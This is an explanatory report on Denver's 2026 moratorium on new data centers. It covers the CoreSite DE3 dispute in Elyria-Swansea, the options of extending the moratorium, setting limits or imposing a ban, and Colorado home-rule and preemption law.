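# Denver's data center moratorium and the possibility of a permanent ban

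## What Mayor Johnston said, and what led to it

Denver stopped accepting applications for new data centers on May 21, 2026. The city has about 50 data centers, which house the computer servers behind email, online banking, video streaming and artificial intelligence. The moratorium, a temporary legal halt, lasts one year while the city writes rules for data centers, which its zoning code does not regulate separately. In October 2026, Mayor Mike Johnston said that a permanent ban on new data centers was possible once the moratorium ends, but he has not proposed one.

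Johnston gave his fullest account of the possible outcomes in August, when the city began recruiting a working group to recommend the new rules. He told Denver7, a local television station, that the city could extend the moratorium, "dramatically restrict" new construction or "decide to not build any more data centers at all." "All those are options," he said. He wanted the group to ask whether residents want data centers in the city and, if so, how many, of what kind and in which neighborhoods. He said residents kept raising water use, electricity costs and noise.

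Six months earlier, Johnston had seemed to expect more data centers. On February 23, he and members of the city council announced that they would seek a moratorium. In a statement that The Colorado Sun (2026) published, he said the pause would let the city put "clear and consistent guardrails in place". Kiowa County Press' *Denver plans to block development of new data centers* describes a video from the same week in which he called for rules that would "make sure we can build data centers that protect all of our values". He acknowledged a need for more data centers and called Denver both pro-business and pro-climate. His office's news release credited the industry with high-paying jobs and property tax revenue. These statements were consistent with his record on AI. According to The Denver Gazette's *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026), Johnston is a major supporter of AI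 who has looked to it for efficiency and revenue while the city tries to close a $200 million budget gap.

Between February and August, Johnston's question to the city changed from on what terms Denver should allow more data centers to whether it should allow any. His policy remained a temporary halt followed by rules. He has stated no preference among the three options, and a mayor has little reason not to name all of them before an advisory group has met, since ruling one out would have decided part of the group's question in advance. The August remarks are good evidence that Johnston no longer excludes a ban, but weak evidence that he wants one. The only option his office has endorsed, even conditionally, is the mildest. Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers* reports that the mayor's office and the moratorium's council sponsors agree that the May 2027 deadline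 should move if necessary.

The idea of allowing no more data centers was not new inside city government. Paul Kashmann, one of those sponsors, said in the February news release that "there remains distance between the Mayor's view and mine". He wanted to find out whether regulations "will or will not" make further development possible in Denver, a question the mayor was also asking publicly by August.

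### Data centers, colocation and megawatts

A data center is a building used mainly to house servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so cooling is a large part of both the design and the debate. Many of Denver's data centers attract little notice. One occupies part of the historic Denver Gas and Electric Building downtown. Chris Hinds, who represents several central neighborhoods on the council, said that about half of the city's data center floor area is in his district, according to Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*.

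CoreSite, the company at the center of the Denver dispute, runs that data center. It is a colocation business, which means it owns the data center and rents space and power to many customers, who bring their own equipment. A customer can rent a single cabinet, a locked cage or a private suite. CoreSite says more than 265 businesses, organizations, network providers and cloud providers are in its Denver facilities, and it argues that they need to be close to the people they serve because distance slows down everyday applications.

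A hyperscale data center is a much larger campus, usually built for one technology company and often drawing 100 megawatts or more. CoreSite says that multi-tenant data centers are typically one-fifth the size and that it does not run "hyperscale AI data centers". The company has a point about size and tenancy, but a multi-tenant data center could still run AI. CoreSite said in an October 2025 release that it was building its new Denver facility partly to meet demand for AI, as Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026) noted.

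A data center's size is usually measured by its rate of electricity use in megawatts (MW), each equal to 1,000 kilowatts. Floor area is a poorer guide because buildings of the same size can hold very different amounts of equipment. A building that draws a steady 18 MW uses 18 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour. In *The data center debate comes to Denver*, Plautz (2026) compared CoreSite's new building to nearly 20,000 homes. If that comparison is based on 18 MW, it assumes an average of about 0.9 kilowatts per home.

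Developers often quote "critical" megawatts, meaning the power available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to that, so the same campus can have two different correct figures.

### CoreSite DE3

The building that set off the dispute is at 4900 Race Street in Elyria-Swansea, a north Denver neighborhood that residents usually group with neighboring Globeville as GES. CoreSite calls the building DE3, its third data center in the city. A concrete plant used to operate on the site. CoreSite says it spent nearly five months removing asbestos and nearly $743,000 cleaning up the soil.

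People living near the data center were among the Denver residents most likely to object, because the area already had three interstate highways, the Suncor oil refinery, a Purina pet food plant, a gas-fired power station and a former smelting area that is a federal Superfund cleanup site. The GES Coalition, a neighborhood nonprofit that also runs a land trust for affordable housing, wrote in a petition that "this cumulative burden is not accidental", and blamed decades of zoning, redlining and highway building. The coalition saw the data center as another industrial site in the neighborhood, even if it was cleaner than the concrete plant.

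In December 2023, CoreSite announced conceptual approval for a three-building campus in Denver, according to APMdigest's *CoreSite Announces Major Expansions in New York and Denver Data Center Campuses* (2023). CoreSite's brochure *Denver DE3* describes a 15-acre campus with about 590,000 square feet and 60 critical MW in all. The first building accounts for about 170,000 square feet and 18 critical MW. In July 2024, the investment firm Stonepeak (2024) announced a joint venture with CoreSite to develop that building for more than $250 million. Stonepeak expected to hold 85 percent of the venture. CoreSite, a subsidiary of the cell-tower company American Tower, would keep the rest and operate the building.

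Stonepeak used "phase" for three steps of 6 MW inside the first building, while Denver officials and reporters generally use it for the buildings themselves. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in June that the first building will use about 18 MW and that the finished campus would draw 65 to 75 MW from the grid of Xcel Energy, the local electric utility. That range fits the company's 60 critical MW with a modest allowance for cooling and other overhead. Morey Wolfson, an energy policy analyst who once worked at the state's utilities commission, told residents in February 2026 that the three buildings would use as much power as the city of Boulder, because he believed they would total roughly 200 MW. The lower range is better supported, since it agrees with plans CoreSite has published since 2023. Even complete, the campus would fall below the 100 MW that often marks a hyperscale site.

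In October 2024 CoreSite asked the city for a tax incentive worth $9 million. People at city hall later regretted the request because it brought the project to the council's attention, which the zoning code did not do at the time. Council president Amanda Sandoval later said the request came to the council from "the administration", which was Johnston's, since he had taken office in July 2023.

City planners approved the building itself as a use by right, which the zoning code allows without a public hearing or a council decision. The site is in a general industrial district, and the planners classified the 18 MW data center as "Wholesale Trade or Storage, General", treating it as a kind of warehouse for zoning purposes. Darrell Watson, the council member for the area, told Denver7 that CoreSite could build "without any community meetings, without the need for City Council to approve".

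CoreSite held its own public meetings. It lists two, along with a job fair, several rounds of written answers and many conversations with community groups, including the GES Coalition. This outreach was voluntary, and much of the later anger is about the fact that nothing residents said during it could have changed the zoning approval. At a packed neighborhood meeting on February 24, 2026, Alfonso Espino, an organizer with the coalition, asked why planners had not required a large development review, and why the city was not already talking about refusing the second and third buildings.

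By then construction was well along and the opposition was organized. Espino's coalition had been circulating its petition, and residents had held a press conference in a neighborhood park on February 13. Dozens of people also gathered outside the construction site that month to demand meetings with the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. Johnston and the council announced their moratorium plan the day before the February 24 meeting. CoreSite did not attend the meeting, citing staff safety after unspecified "developments over the weekend", so officials from the city, the state health department, Denver Water and Xcel were left to answer questions about noise, air and water.

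Residents gave CoreSite a written "Good Neighbor" proposal, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver’s Elyria-Swansea residents fight new data center*. They demanded full disclosure of the electricity load, water use and plans for backup generators, as well as safeguards against using the building for mass surveillance and deportation. That last demand is hard to meet at a colocation site, where the computing belongs to the tenants, and CoreSite lists government among its likely customers. The company said it remained committed to the city's mediation process for a Good Neighbor Agreement.

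The moratorium came too late to affect CoreSite's first building, which was nearly complete by August and is expected by the company to open in late 2026. The second and third buildings had no permits. When the mayor announced the plan in February, city officials said they knew of no other upcoming data center in Denver, so the rest of CoreSite's campus was the only known project a moratorium could halt.

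### The vote of May 18, 2026

The council took about seven weeks to pass the ordinance. A committee approved it for filing on March 31 and the full council ordered its publication on April 13, according to the online tracker *Colorado Moratoria*. Meanwhile, state lawmakers let two competing data center bills die. At the final hearing, council member Diana Romero Campbell said she was grateful Denver was "not waiting for the state to decide", News From The States reported.

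Nearly 60 people signed up to speak at that hearing on May 18. The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months* quotes Daniel Riley of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation, who accepted that the questions about energy, water and community engagement were legitimate but called a blanket moratorium on an entire industry the wrong tool for answering them. The Downtown Denver Partnership was neutral and said it was reasonable to study the effects before writing rules. Sergio Cordova of the pipefitters' local pointed to the years of maintenance and retrofitting work that follow construction, and Julian Aguilar of the electrical workers' union said the CoreSite project could mean at least ten years of wages and benefits for the union's members.

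Many of the other speakers came from Globeville and Elyria-Swansea, and some of them wanted more than a one-year pause. Jesus Loaiza urged the council to skip the moratorium and go straight to a ban. "I want it to be clear that a pause is not enough," he said, Denver7 reported. Others accepted the moratorium as a step toward a full and permanent ban. Alessandra Chavira, a community activist, told the station that ideally data centers, including CoreSite's, would shut down altogether, which goes further than any of the options Johnston later named. Speakers had therefore publicly called for a ban three months before the mayor listed it as a possibility.

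After more than two hours of testimony, several council members said they regretted that the city had let the CoreSite building go ahead. Sandoval called the episode "a misstep" and told the neighborhood, "I'm sorry that I did not stop that data center," referring to the $9 million request. Refusing the incentive probably would not have stopped the project. It would have made the building more expensive for CoreSite, but the zoning code would still have allowed it. Kevin Flynn, another member, criticized the code, saying that a category meant for storage and trade "really doesn't speak to what this facility is".

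CoreSite's spokesperson said the moratorium was "not about CoreSite" and offered to give the future working group accurate information. In response to the complaint that Denver was turning business away, Kashmann said the city was no longer open to unregulated businesses that threaten public health and welfare. The vote was unanimous. Flor Alvidrez said she had seen the administration's task forces fail "over and over again", but she voted yes to "make sure that no more are being built right now".

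## What a pause, a limit and a ban would each stop

Denver's moratorium halts applications for projects "where a data center is the proposed primary use". That wording comes from the ordinance's title, on an April agenda reproduced by tldrgov (2026), an online digest of government meetings. The ordinance is file 26-0431 in the council's records, according to Hoodline's *Longmont pulls plug on mega data centers* (2026). A property's primary use is its main purpose, so the title leaves out accessory uses, which only serve the main one, such as a hospital's server room.

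Oladimeji (2026) reports in *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* that the city has stopped accepting, processing and approving zoning permits, site development plans and amendments for data centers. A zoning permit confirms that a project complies with the zoning code, and a site development plan shows the layout of a larger project. Developers need these approvals before they build. Because the moratorium also covers amendments, an operator who wants to change an approved plan may have to wait too.

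A halt on accepting applications goes further than a halt on approving them. If Denver had kept accepting applications during the year, developers who applied could have argued in May 2027 that the city must judge their projects under the old rules.

Oladimeji reports that the moratorium exempts facilities devoted mainly to communications or telecommunications, and projects that already had permits. The second exemption protects CoreSite's first building, but Broadband Breakfast reported that the moratorium blocks the other two planned for its campus. Alex Foster, a spokesperson for the city's planning department, had told Axios in March that a moratorium would not stop those two but would make them follow any new rules. The two accounts are consistent if Foster meant the period after the moratorium. CoreSite cannot get permits for the two buildings now, and the new rules will determine whether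 it can get them later.

Officials have also said new rules could apply to the first building. Council member Darrell Watson said it would be "held accountable for any of those new regulations", according to Denver7's *Denver city leaders launch data center working group*. The city was more cautious in February, saying only that existing data centers could be expected to follow new guidelines. A noise limit can apply to a data center that is already running, but a zoning change that stops new ones ordinarily lets existing ones stay.

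The moratorium ends on May 21, 2027, or earlier if Denver adopts rules for data centers. Johnston told Denver7 that the end date did not guarantee that the city would welcome data centers back. But if the moratorium expired before the council replaced it, the rules that allowed CoreSite to build would apply again.

### How the zoning code treated data centers

Denver adopted its current zoning code in 2010. The code sets out which uses are allowed in each district of the city, but it gave data centers no category of their own. Paul Kashmann, one of the moratorium's sponsors, told Denver7 that the city treats them "more or less" like any other industrial use.

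A zoning code cannot list every use, so Denver's zoning administrator decides how to treat the ones it omits. According to the City of Denver's *Denver Zoning Code* page, people have 15 days to appeal such a decision to the Board of Adjustment. The planners' decision to class CoreSite's building as storage largely determined what followed, because the industrial district allowed storage by right.

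Watson objects that data centers can go into industrial areas across the city, which he told Denver7 are "predominantly communities of color". His objection applies best to large, separate buildings like CoreSite's. Foster told Axios that 46 data centers operate in Denver and that only five of them fill entire buildings, which range from 53,000 to 188,000 square feet. The other 41 share buildings, and about half of the city's data center floor area is in the central neighborhoods, so new rules for industrial districts alone would miss much of Denver's existing data center industry.

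### Extending the moratorium, setting limits or banning the use

Johnston's three options are easy to confuse because news coverage often uses "ban" for both temporary halts and permanent rules. *A big Utah city bans data centers* (Semerad, 2026), for example, describes a six-month moratorium in Salt Lake City. The city council passed it 6 to 0 in November, without a public hearing, after a company proposed a data center in the Northpoint neighborhood.

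An extended moratorium would continue the halt on applications until a later date. It would stop the same projects as the current moratorium, and developers would still not know what they could build afterward. The council could extend the moratorium with another ordinance, without changing the zoning code. Cleveland's council approved a three-month pause that it can extend by up to three more months, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). Denver might need an extension to avoid a gap between the moratorium and new rules, since Johnston has said only that the rules could be in place before 2028.

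A limit would allow some data centers and refuse others. To write one, the council would pass a text amendment, which is a change to the wording of the zoning code. The amendment would define a data center as a separate use and then set the conditions under which each district allows it. Those conditions can take several forms:

- **Size.** The code can set a maximum floor area or amount of power.
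- **District.** The code can allow data centers in some zoning districts and not in others, or require a minimum distance from homes.
- **Special permit.** A developer may have to win approval for each project at a hearing. Tucson's draft rules, as the City of Tucson's *Data Centers FAQ* (2026) describes them, would send data centers larger than 50,000 square feet to the mayor and council for a special exception.
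- **Performance standard.** The code can regulate what a data center does, for example by limiting its noise at the property line.

Cities can combine several kinds of limits. Minneapolis plans to restrict the size and location of data centers, reduce their noise and require them to report their expected energy and water use, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* page. The city lists five chapters of its zoning code that may change as a result, including those on definitions, uses and development standards.

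The special permit would most directly address Watson's complaint that CoreSite could build without a council vote. Tucson's version would apply widely in Denver, where all five data centers that fill entire buildings are larger than 50,000 square feet. It might not stop any of them, since elected officials could approve every application.

Johnston's phrase "dramatically restrict" could cover anything from a strict noise standard to a size limit too low for any commercial data center to meet. Boulder County's proposed code change, *DC-26-0003*, is close to the second. Its limit on computing power was first 75 kilowatts and is now 50. It would still be a limit rather than a ban, because a small data center could still get approval.

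A ban would prohibit data centers in every zoning district. The council would need a text amendment that defines a data center, states that no district allows one as a primary use, and prevents planners from approving one under another category. Leaving data centers out of the code would not be enough, because the code already left them out and planners still approved CoreSite's building as storage.

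The council would also have to deal with properties that the city left out of its 2010 code update. Those properties still follow the previous code, Former Chapter 59. If the council amended only the newer code, a data center might remain possible on some of that land.

A ban on expansion is harder to write than a ban on new construction. Seattle's moratorium covers applications to establish or expand a data center and to convert a building into one, according to the City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning*. An operator can expand a data center by enlarging the building, but can also increase its power use by installing denser equipment in the same space. If Denver defined expansion by floor area alone, existing data centers could keep increasing their electricity use under a ban on new ones.

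No pause, limit or ban would by itself close a data center that is already operating. Some speakers at the May hearing wanted such closures, but they would take a separate and much more aggressive law.

#### What "permanent" means

A permanent ban would have no end date, but a later council could repeal it with another text amendment, and voters could repeal it through a ballot measure. Denver changes its zoning code often. A bundle of text changes took effect in February 2025, and the version on the city's website in 2026 included amendments through May 7 of that year. The ban would have to be in the city charter, which only voters can amend, to prevent a later council from repealing it.

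A moratorium expires and applications resume unless a council majority votes to renew it, while a ban stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it. For a developer, holding land until a known date in 2027 may be worth the cost, but holding it in the hope that a different council will lift a ban is much riskier.

### Size thresholds in other cities

The title of Denver's ordinance sets no minimum size, so its wording would cover a small building that a company put up mainly for its own servers as well as a hyperscale campus. Other cities have set a threshold to stop large data centers without stopping small ones.

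Seattle's moratorium has a high size threshold. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* defines a data center as a facility that mainly stores and processes digital data, has a power capacity of more than 20 megavolt-amperes and needs uninterruptible power. The last condition might exclude some cryptocurrency mines, which can often shut down for a while without much harm. The council passed the ordinance 9–0 on June 9, 2026 (City of Seattle, 2026).

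A megavolt-ampere (MVA) measures the total electrical load that cables and transformers must carry. Some of that load does no useful work, so the figure in megawatts is usually a little lower. The ratio between the two is the power factor:

megawatts = megavolt-amperes × power factor

With a power factor of 0.95, which is realistic for a modern data center, Seattle's 20 MVA is equal to 19 MW.

Savannah, Georgia, set its threshold at about half of that. Its *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) applies to data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 MW or more, and also forbids owners to convert warehouses and large industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet into data centers. The conversion rule covers owners whom a power threshold can miss because they start with a little equipment in a very large building and add more later. CoreSite's first Denver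 building, at about 170,000 square feet, would be too small for the conversion rule but well above the power threshold.

Loveland, a city north of Denver, began a yearlong moratorium in October 2026 and is considering a special review process for larger data centers. Its staff had not drafted any regulations by mid-October, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland’s yearlong data-center moratorium began in October, staff says* (2026).

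These tests depend on a building's purpose and size, not on whether its computers run AI. A ban that used them would also stop data centers built for banking or video streaming. A test for AI would be hard to apply to a colocation building, whose tenants can change what they run without asking the city. CoreSite has told Axios that its facilities do not train AI models but support AI in products such as voice assistants and navigation apps. To use an AI test, Denver would have to decide whether that kind of support counts and how to check for it.

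### Four test cases

Denver could base a pause, a limit or a ban on its current primary-use wording or on a size threshold. The table shows how the current wording and a 10 MW threshold would each apply to new applications for four kinds of project.

| Project | Primary-use wording | 10 MW threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital server room | Not covered | Not covered |
| Downtown building where networks interconnect | Unclear | Depends on how the city counts tenants |
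| 18 MW colocation building | Covered | Covered if the city counts planned capacity |
| 70 MW campus built in stages | Covered, except buildings with permits | Covered if the city counts the whole campus |

**A hospital server room** is the easiest of the four because the hospital is the primary use and the servers support it. Some cities state this exemption explicitly. Wording from the City of Paris, Texas, which may be only a draft, exempts a server room that is "clearly accessory to the principal use" and does not operate as an independent data center.

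The answer is less certain if a hospital group puts its servers in a separate building and uses them for clinics elsewhere in the city. In Minneapolis, the usual exemption covers only servers that serve the property they are on, so this building might not qualify. In Denver, the zoning administrator would probably have to decide whether the building was accessory. enCodePlus' *Denver, CO Zoning Code Sample* requires accessory structures to be common and customary for the primary use and incidental to it. A 10 MW threshold would avoid this question, because a hospital's servers would almost certainly draw much less.

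**A downtown building where networks interconnect** is the hardest case for Denver's wording. Internet providers, telephone companies and cloud companies rent space there to connect their cables directly to one another. If the building's main purpose is to pass traffic between networks, the telecommunications exclusion should apply. But the same rooms may hold ordinary servers, and the city could reach different answers about the main purpose depending on whether it compared floor area, electricity use or the number of tenants.

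The city would also have to decide whether to judge the primary use of a whole building or of each tenant's space. If a company turned one floor of an office tower into a data center, that would be the primary use of the floor but not of the tower. Cleveland reduced this problem by pausing only "standalone, principal-use" data centers. If Denver looked at whole buildings, a ban would not cover the most common kind of data center in the city, since 41 of the 46 that Foster counted share a building. If it looked at each tenant's space, a ban could stop a company from adding a few rooms of servers downtown.

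A 10 MW threshold has a similar problem. Most tenants would probably fall below it, but their combined use might exceed it. A rule that counted the whole building could disqualify the last tenant's application because of electricity earlier tenants already used.

**An 18 MW colocation building** is clearly a data center under Denver's wording, because it has no other main purpose. It is also well above 10 MW when complete, but operators often install equipment in steps. If the city counted only the equipment in each application, every 6 MW step in CoreSite's first building would fall below a 10 MW threshold. To cover such a building, the rule would have to count the capacity that the building could eventually hold.

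This building would be very close to Seattle's threshold. The 18 MW figure in CoreSite's plans is critical power. *What’s the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* (Booth, 2026) gives 65 to 75 MW for the full campus, which implies overhead of about 8 to 25 percent on top of the planned 60 critical MW. With the same overhead, the first building would need 19.5 to 22.5 MW in all, or roughly 20.5 to 24 MVA at a power factor of 0.95, and Seattle's definition would cover it. If the city counted only the computing equipment, the figure would be about 19 MVA and the definition would not cover it.

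**A 70 MW campus built in stages** is close to what CoreSite has planned. Denver's wording covers each building that lacks a permit, however large the others are. A 10 MW threshold would also cover each of CoreSite's buildings, because the second and third would average 21 critical MW. Another developer could avoid the threshold by splitting 70 MW across eight separate buildings of 8.75 MW each. The code could prevent this by treating neighboring buildings under common ownership as a single data center.

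Because CoreSite is building its campus in stages, the three outcomes would also leave it with different campuses. A longer moratorium would delay the second and third buildings. A limit might allow them with conditions, such as quieter cooling equipment or a smaller size. A ban would leave CoreSite with 18 of its planned 60 critical MW, unless it could show that it already had a legal right to build the rest.

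## Whether Denver has the legal power to ban data centers

Denver probably has the power to ban new data centers under current Colorado law, but the state legislature could take that power away. The argument for the power has three premises:

1. Denver is a home-rule city, which means that the state constitution lets it govern its own local affairs.
2. Zoning is normally a local matter.
3. No state law now requires cities to admit data centers.

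The premises concern only whether the city can pass and enforce a ban, not whether it would then owe some landowners money.

### Home rule and zoning

Denver is a home-rule city. Article XX of the Colorado constitution gives such cities power over their "local and municipal matters" and makes their ordinances on those matters prevail over conflicting state law. The Colorado Supreme Court said in *Voss v. Lundvall Bros., Inc.* (1992) that a home-rule city has every power over local matters that the legislature has, unless the city's own charter restricts it. Denver therefore does not need a state statute that mentions data centers. A developer could still look in the charter for a limit on the council's zoning power, but Denver's voters could remove it.

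A 1974 state law, the Local Government Land Use Control Enabling Act, lets cities and counties regulate land use based on its effect on "the community or surrounding areas", which would cover noise or diesel exhaust. But where another state law sets specific land-use requirements, those requirements control, as the Colorado Supreme Court explained in *Droste v. The Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin* (2007). The constitution also does not reserve zoning for cities alone.

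Colorado courts divide subjects into matters of local, statewide and mixed concern. On a purely local matter, a home-rule ordinance overrides a conflicting state statute, so Denver could require its employees to live in the city despite a state law to the contrary. On a statewide or mixed matter, the state statute prevails if the two conflict, but otherwise the ordinance stands.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass’n* (2016) lists four factors that courts weigh when they choose a category:

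- whether the state needs uniform rules
- whether the local rule has serious effects on people outside the city
- whether the state or local governments have traditionally regulated the subject
- whether the state constitution assigns the subject to either of them

A court would probably treat a data center ban as a matter of mixed state and local concern. Cities have traditionally decided where industrial buildings can go, while the state regulates the electric utilities that serve them, and the constitution doesn't assign the regulation of data centers to either.

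Developers' best argument would be that a ban has effects outside Denver. In the Longmont case, the court worried that one city's fracking ban could encourage others until together they amounted to a statewide ban. Data center restrictions have already spread in Colorado. *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a position paper from the Colorado Renewable Energy Society, lists moratoria in Denver, Longmont, Broomfield and four other counties as of July. The society wants every jurisdiction to adopt one until the legislature acts.

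Denver could answer that companies can still build data centers elsewhere. Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* reported in August that neighboring Aurora had rejected a moratorium and that Douglas County had approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center in Parker.

Whether a court treats a ban as a local or a mixed matter would probably not decide a case today. If it is a local matter, the ban prevails over state law. If it is a mixed matter, a conflicting state law would override the ban, but a developer would first have to find such a law.

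### How state law can override a city ordinance

Preemption occurs when state or federal law overrides a local law. In Colorado it can be express, when the legislature clearly forbids local regulation of a subject, or implied, when state rules cover the subject so fully that they leave no room for local ones. A court can also find an operational conflict, where a local law interferes with a state law even though the legislature left cities some authority.

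Under the Longmont opinion, a local measure creates an operational conflict with state law if it would "materially impede or destroy a state interest". A measure that forbids what state law authorizes always meets this test. Judges normally compare the state and local laws themselves and do not hear evidence about their practical effects. Denver's studies of water or noise, or evidence of lost investment, would therefore have little effect on whether a court struck down a ban for conflicting with state law.

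Denver's power to ban data centers depends largely on what counts as state authorization. Kramer (2019) points out in *Colorado Preemption Law* that state law tolerates everything it does not forbid. Cities could regulate very little if they could not prohibit what the state merely tolerates.

Kramer's main example is *Ryals v. City of Englewood*, which the Colorado Supreme Court decided in early 2016. Englewood barred certain sex offenders from living near schools, parks and similar places, which put 99 percent of the city off limits to them. State law required officers to approve an offender's new home, but the court upheld the ordinance because state approval was only one of the conditions for moving there.

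The *Longmont* ruling came within four months of *Ryals* and was much less favorable to cities. Kramer, one of Longmont's lawyers in the case, argues that the two decisions are hard to reconcile and that courts could follow either. Denver has a good case under both. A state air permit for a data center's backup generators, for example, looks like the approval in *Ryals*, since it would not entitle the owner to build on a particular site. To win under *Longmont*, a developer would have to identify a state interest in data centers that a ban impedes.

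### The oil and gas cases

Colorado's closest precedents for a citywide ban on an industry concern oil and gas, and the cities lost all three of the main cases.

In August 1985, Greeley gave Lundvall Brothers a permit to drill four gas wells in a residential zone. The next month the city council banned all drilling in Greeley, which nullified the permit, and voters approved a second ban in November. A lower court held that cities could not regulate oil and gas at all. In 1992 the Colorado Supreme Court held that Greeley could regulate drilling but could not ban it completely.

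The court based much of its reasoning on geology. Oil and gas lie in underground pools that cross city limits, and wells often have to follow a pattern set by the pool's pressure. If one city bans drilling, some of the oil and gas may be wasted, production outside the city may cost more, and some owners may lose their fair share of the pool.

Longmont's voters went further in 2012 by putting a ban on fracking in the city charter. Fracking injects fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil and gas. An industry association sued, and the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission joined the suit on the association's side. The Colorado Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban in May 2016.

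The stated purpose of state law at the time was to let each pool produce "up to its maximum efficient rate of production". The commission had also written detailed rules on matters including fracking chemicals and the location of waste pits. Under Longmont's ban, a company could not frack even if it followed all of those rules, and the court concluded that the ban made the rules superfluous.

Putting a data center ban in its charter would not protect Denver from this outcome, because state law overrode Longmont's ban even though it was in that city's charter. Environmental groups also argued that Longmont's ban protected residents' constitutional rights to life and safety and so took priority over any statute. The court rejected this argument because it would let almost any local rule escape preemption. Elyria-Swansea residents could expect a court to reject the same argument for a data center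 ban.

On the same day, the Colorado Supreme Court struck down a five-year fracking moratorium that Fort Collins voters had approved in 2013. The city said it needed a temporary "time-out" to study fracking's effects on health and property values. *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016) calls such a long halt "different in kind" from a brief one but does not decide whether a materially shorter moratorium would be legal.

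In 2019, Senate Bill 19-181 changed the law behind these rulings. It replaced the state's policy of fostering oil and gas production with one of regulating it to protect health, safety and the environment. It also gave local governments clearer authority over where wells go and how they affect the surface, and allowed local rules to be stricter than the state's. Local rules must still be reasonable, so the law did not plainly legalize a total ban. The earlier rulings are no longer a reliable guide to what a city can do about drilling, but the court's test for conflicts between state and local law still applies to other subjects.

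### Why the analogy to data centers is weak

Colorado has no data center law comparable to the oil and gas law that preempted Longmont's fracking ban. No statute calls for the maximum efficient development of data centers, and no state commission licenses them.

A company that cannot build a data center in Denver can look for land elsewhere, whereas a gas company can reach the gas under a city only by drilling into that pool. The alternative site may be worse, especially for a colocation business that needs to be close to its customers and to other networks. The company would then lose money, but no resource shared with other owners would be wasted.

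A developer could argue that the state has an interest in attracting very large electricity customers, citing two laws, from 2018 and 2025, that allow discounted rates for them. CRES has asked lawmakers to repeal both. Under *Ryals*, Denver should still win, because a law about the price of electricity does not authorize anyone to put a building in a particular place.

Colorado has no state agency that regulates data centers, which may help Denver in court. In both the Greeley and Longmont cases, the Oil and Gas Conservation Commission opposed the city, so judges heard from the state that a local ban harmed its interests. Kramer suggests that a state agency joining a challenge can weigh heavily. If a company sued Denver today, no such agency could join the suit, though the governor or attorney general could still take a side.

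### How long a moratorium can last

Denver's current moratorium has stronger legal support than a ban would. In 2003, Pitkin County stopped processing most land-use applications in an area near Aspen while it wrote a master plan that the legislature had required. The Droste family, which owned about 925 acres there, sued, arguing that state law limited such moratoria to six months.

The Colorado Supreme Court upheld the moratorium, which had lasted about ten months. It reasoned that the power to plan land use implies a power to halt development for a reasonable time while the planning is done. Without a halt, landowners have an incentive to build before the new rules take effect. The court held that the six-month limit applies to temporary restrictions that counties adopt without a public hearing.

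Two justices dissented. Justice Eid objected that Pitkin's moratorium had no end date, so its terms would have let the county continue it for twenty or thirty months. She also thought the legislature's six-month limit applied to all such moratoria, even if a county held a hearing.

Denver avoided the first objection by setting an end date. It also held its hearing before the council voted, while Pitkin County held one almost a month after its moratorium began. The six-month limit is in a statute about county commissioners, so it probably doesn't apply to a home-rule city. A one-year halt for a specific planning task is therefore easy to defend under *Droste*.

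Repeated extensions would be harder to defend. Boulder County imposed a moratorium on oil and gas applications in 2012 and extended or re-imposed it eight times in five years, according to the State of Colorado's *The State's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2017). In another filing in the same lawsuit, the State of Colorado (2017) argued that the county was trying to evade the 2016 rulings by repeatedly renewing a halt it called temporary.

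Colorado could argue that Boulder County's moratorium conflicted with a state statute, but a challenger in Denver would have no such statute to cite. After several extensions, though, a developer could argue that Denver's moratorium had lasted longer than the city reasonably needed to write rules. The town of Lochbuie could face that argument sooner because its data center moratorium is set to last five years, as long as the one Fort Collins lost in court.

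*Droste* would not help Denver much in defending a permanent ban, because the court approved a halt meant to give the county time to plan. The city would have to rely on its general power over land use instead.

### The two failed bills of 2026

State lawmakers considered two competing data center bills in 2026. Neither appears to have required cities to allow data centers, but either could have made a local ban easier to challenge.

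House Bill 26-1030 would have offered incentives. The Colorado General Assembly's *Data Center & Utility Modernization* (2026), the official summary of the bill as introduced, describes an exemption from all state sales and use tax on qualifying purchases for 20 years, with a possible 10-year extension. To qualify, an operator would have had to:

- invest at least $250 million within five years
- break ground within two years of certification
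- create jobs and meet wage standards for construction
- meet standards for energy efficiency, water management and backup power

A new nine-member state authority would have certified the projects. The summary mentions no power to override local zoning, and the bill would have let cities and counties decide whether to waive their own sales taxes.

The main objection was the cost. Legislative staff estimated that the exemption would reduce state revenue by at least $29 million a year, The Colorado Sun reported. Earthjustice's *Colorado Advocates* quotes Kathy White of the Colorado Fiscal Institute, who said the state could not afford a major tax break for some of the world's wealthiest companies while facing a budget shortfall of nearly $1 billion.

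Senate Bill 26-102 would have required large data centers to obtain renewable power, use water efficiently and limit pollution from backup generators. Developers would also have had to seek meaningful community input in historically polluted neighborhoods such as Elyria-Swansea. The bill offered no tax breaks.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-102* (2026) records a hearing of almost six hours on March 18. Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition supported the bill. Julian Aguilar of the electrical workers and Sergio Cordova of the pipefitters opposed it, two months before both men spoke at Denver's moratorium hearing. Among local governments, Boulder County supported the bill, a Weld County commissioner opposed it, and Clear Creek and Eagle counties asked for amendments.

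Both bills failed when their sponsors could not find enough votes in committee, according to CRES, which supported the Senate bill. CRES blames the Senate bill's defeat on the Data Center Coalition, some labor unions and corporate lobbyists, and says the possibility of a governor's veto may have weakened support. It attributes the House bill's failure largely to the state's budget shortfall and public demand for protection from higher electricity bills.

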